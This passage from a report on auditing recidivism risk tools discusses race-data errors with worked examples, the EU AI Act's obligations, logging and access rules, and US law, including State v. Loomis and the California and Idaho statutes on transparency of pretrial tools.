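An auditor can compare racial groups only if someone has recorded race, and many European bodies do not record it. The Catalan study compared Spanish nationals with foreigners, which would not reveal worse treatment of citizens from ethnic minorities. Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier work showing that guessing race from a surname or address is unreliable for measuring disparities. Addresses are especially unreliable if the tool itself uses the neighbourhood, because the auditor could mistake a difference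 between neighbourhoods for a difference between races.

Records of race, where they exist, may contain the person's own answer, an officer's impression or an entry copied from an old file. Random errors in these records usually shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose the records list 10% of group A as group B and 10% of group B as group A. Whole-system accuracy would appear to be 77.2% for group A and 70.8% for group B, a gap of 6.4 points instead of 8. The gap in coverage would fall from 40 points to 32.

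Errors can also run mainly in one direction, for instance if a court's software has no category for Hispanic people and staff enter many of them as white. If 300 of group B's 1,000 people were recorded as group A and there were no other errors, the accuracy gap would appear to be 6.2 points.

Missing race entries can instead make the gap look larger. Suppose staff left race blank for 200 people in group B because the court released them quickly, and 180 of the decisions about them were right. Leaving them out would lower group B's accuracy to 520/800, or 65%, and widen the gap to 13 points. An auditor should report how many people have no recorded race and check whether their scores, deferral rates and outcomes differ from everyone else's.

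The most useful check is to ask a random sample of people how they describe their race and compare their answers with the file. If that is impossible, the auditor can compare entries for the same person in police, court and prison records, then repeat the analysis using each source. To limit privacy risks, a regulator or another trusted body could hold the race data, link them to the case codes and give the auditor only the results for each group. Zaccour and colleagues mention that such arrangements might ease the conflict between privacy and reliable audits.

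### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will give public authorities strong powers over recidivism tools, but most of the duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the main requirements on such tools from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Annex III of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists high-risk uses of AI. These include tools that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The Act defines these authorities to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so they can include prison and probation services. Tools that help courts interpret facts and apply the law are in a separate high-risk category.

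Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics) or on personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not apply to tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about criminal activity. The Act classifies those tools as high-risk instead. It exempts some listed systems from that category if they pose little risk, but not if they profile people. The European Commission has applied this rule to tools that assess the danger of domestic violence, and the same reasoning should cover tools that predict reoffending. An agency could not avoid the rules by arguing that its tool only advises or that it abstains in difficult cases.

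It is not entirely clear whether the Act covers the simplest tools. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A points table whose weights come from a statistical analysis falls somewhere between the two. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

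Existing tools have longer to comply. If an agency puts a tool into service before December 2, 2027, the requirements apply once its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change. Moving a deferral threshold could send many more people from one group to judges, but it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change.

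#### Logs and access for authorities

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems will have to log events automatically. The supplier and the agency using the tool must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That minimum is much too short for a recidivism audit. Pennsylvania's three-year follow-up starts when a person leaves prison, so for someone who serves two years, an auditor would need logs kept for at least five years. The Act also does not specifically require a tool to record the predictions it withholds.

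Each country's market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, will have broad access. Under Article 74, which activeMind.legal reproduces, suppliers must give it full access to their documentation and the data used to train and test the system, if necessary through a remote connection. Authorities can also request the logs a supplier controls. Access to source code is more limited. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, an authority can get the code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and has already exhausted the tests it can run with the data and documentation or found them insufficient. It must keep what it learns confidential.

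For tools used in law enforcement and the courts, data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies will do this work. They are not allowed to interfere with judges acting in their judicial role. They should still be able to examine a vendor's deferral rule, but the restriction could make them reluctant to compare individual judges' decisions, even though the whole system's accuracy depends on those decisions. The European Commission noted in a 2026 report that countries were still designating their authorities.

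Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation under the Act that they need for their work. The authority must provide it without undue delay and, if necessary, must get it from the supplier or the agency using the tool.

#### Sensitive data

The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which allows suppliers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Agencies that use the systems may also do this but are not required to. One condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, synthetic records consistently hid real gaps, which is evidence that synthetic data would fall short.

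Article 4a also requires that no other party receive or access the data, so an outside auditor cannot use it to obtain each person's ethnic origin. The supplier or agency could run the auditor's calculations and hand over totals, or the auditor could look for another legal basis, such as a research exemption in data protection law. Age, sex and nationality are not among the sensitive categories, so comparisons like those in Catalonia don't depend on Article 4a. Ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

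### Courts and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law that opens recidivism tools to auditors. In the best-known court case, *State v. Loomis*, a defendant argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score at sentencing when he could not examine its secret formula. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, reasoning that he could check his answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had not relied on the score alone.

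Checking the inputs would not have helped Loomis find a mistake in the formula or a higher error rate for one race. The court barred judges from using the COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required the written warnings that accompany the score to disclose that the developer keeps its method secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it does not stop an agency from voluntarily giving auditors access.

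California and Idaho have gone further, but only for tools used before trial. The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires local agencies to publish each item in their tool, how staff score it and how much weight it has. Before choosing a tool, an agency must make sure it could meet this requirement, which rules out vendors who insist on a secret formula. At least every three years, the agency must test the tool for accuracy and for bias by gender, race or ethnicity, and publish the study.

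The Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, must also publish yearly figures for programs covered by the law's reporting rules, including each tool's predictive accuracy by gender, race or ethnicity, and offence type, and the share of cases in which the judge departed from the recommendation. Its *Pretrial Release* provides validation studies of four tools, and Judicial Council of California (2024) lists the counties that use each one. Los Angeles, for example, uses the Public Safety Assessment, the tool tested in Dane County.

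SB 36 does not mention abstention, so an agency could report a tool's accuracy on decided cases without saying how many cases from each group the tool left to judges. An auditor could still calculate the missing predictions from the published weights, but would need each person's inputs. The Judicial Council may share individual records only under a research contract that protects privacy by anonymising them. The contract should preserve the inputs, because an auditor without several of them might not be able to reproduce the scores.

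Idaho was the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial tools, according to the privacy group EPIC (*Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments*, 2019). The public may inspect, audit and test all documents and data the builder used to develop or validate a tool (FindLaw, *Pretrial risk assessment tools*). Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores. Neither the builder nor an agency using the tool can cite trade secrets to block disclosure of this material in a lawsuit. Counsel Stack's *Idaho Statutes* lists the law as current in 2026.

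Idaho's law does not require agencies to validate a tool as free of bias before using it, although the original bill, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019), would have. The law covers records about a tool's continuing use and validation, but it does not make clear whether these include predictions in individual cases. An auditor could argue that they include withheld predictions, but the law does not require anyone to save those predictions.

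### What independent researchers can demand

In Idaho, anyone can demand the material a builder used to develop or validate a pretrial tool. In California, anyone can read the weights, validation studies and yearly totals, but a researcher has no right to individual records. Elsewhere in the United States, researchers depend mainly on agreements, public records requests like ProPublica's, and lawsuits like the one that produced Evans and Koulish's data.

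The EU's AI Act gives independent researchers no right of access to recidivism tools, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to share data with approved researchers. The AI Act's public register will be of limited help, because only authorities can see the entries for law enforcement systems. A researcher who suspects a problem can complain to the market surveillance authority, which has the power to investigate. Otherwise, researchers must get the agency's cooperation, as Singh and Castillo did in Catalonia, or file a request under national freedom of information law.

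A court or prison service can avoid much of this difficulty when it buys a tool. The contract can require the minimum log, give the buyer ownership of it, and let independent auditors use it and publish what they find. Vendors are more likely to accept those terms before the sale than after an auditor has found a problem.
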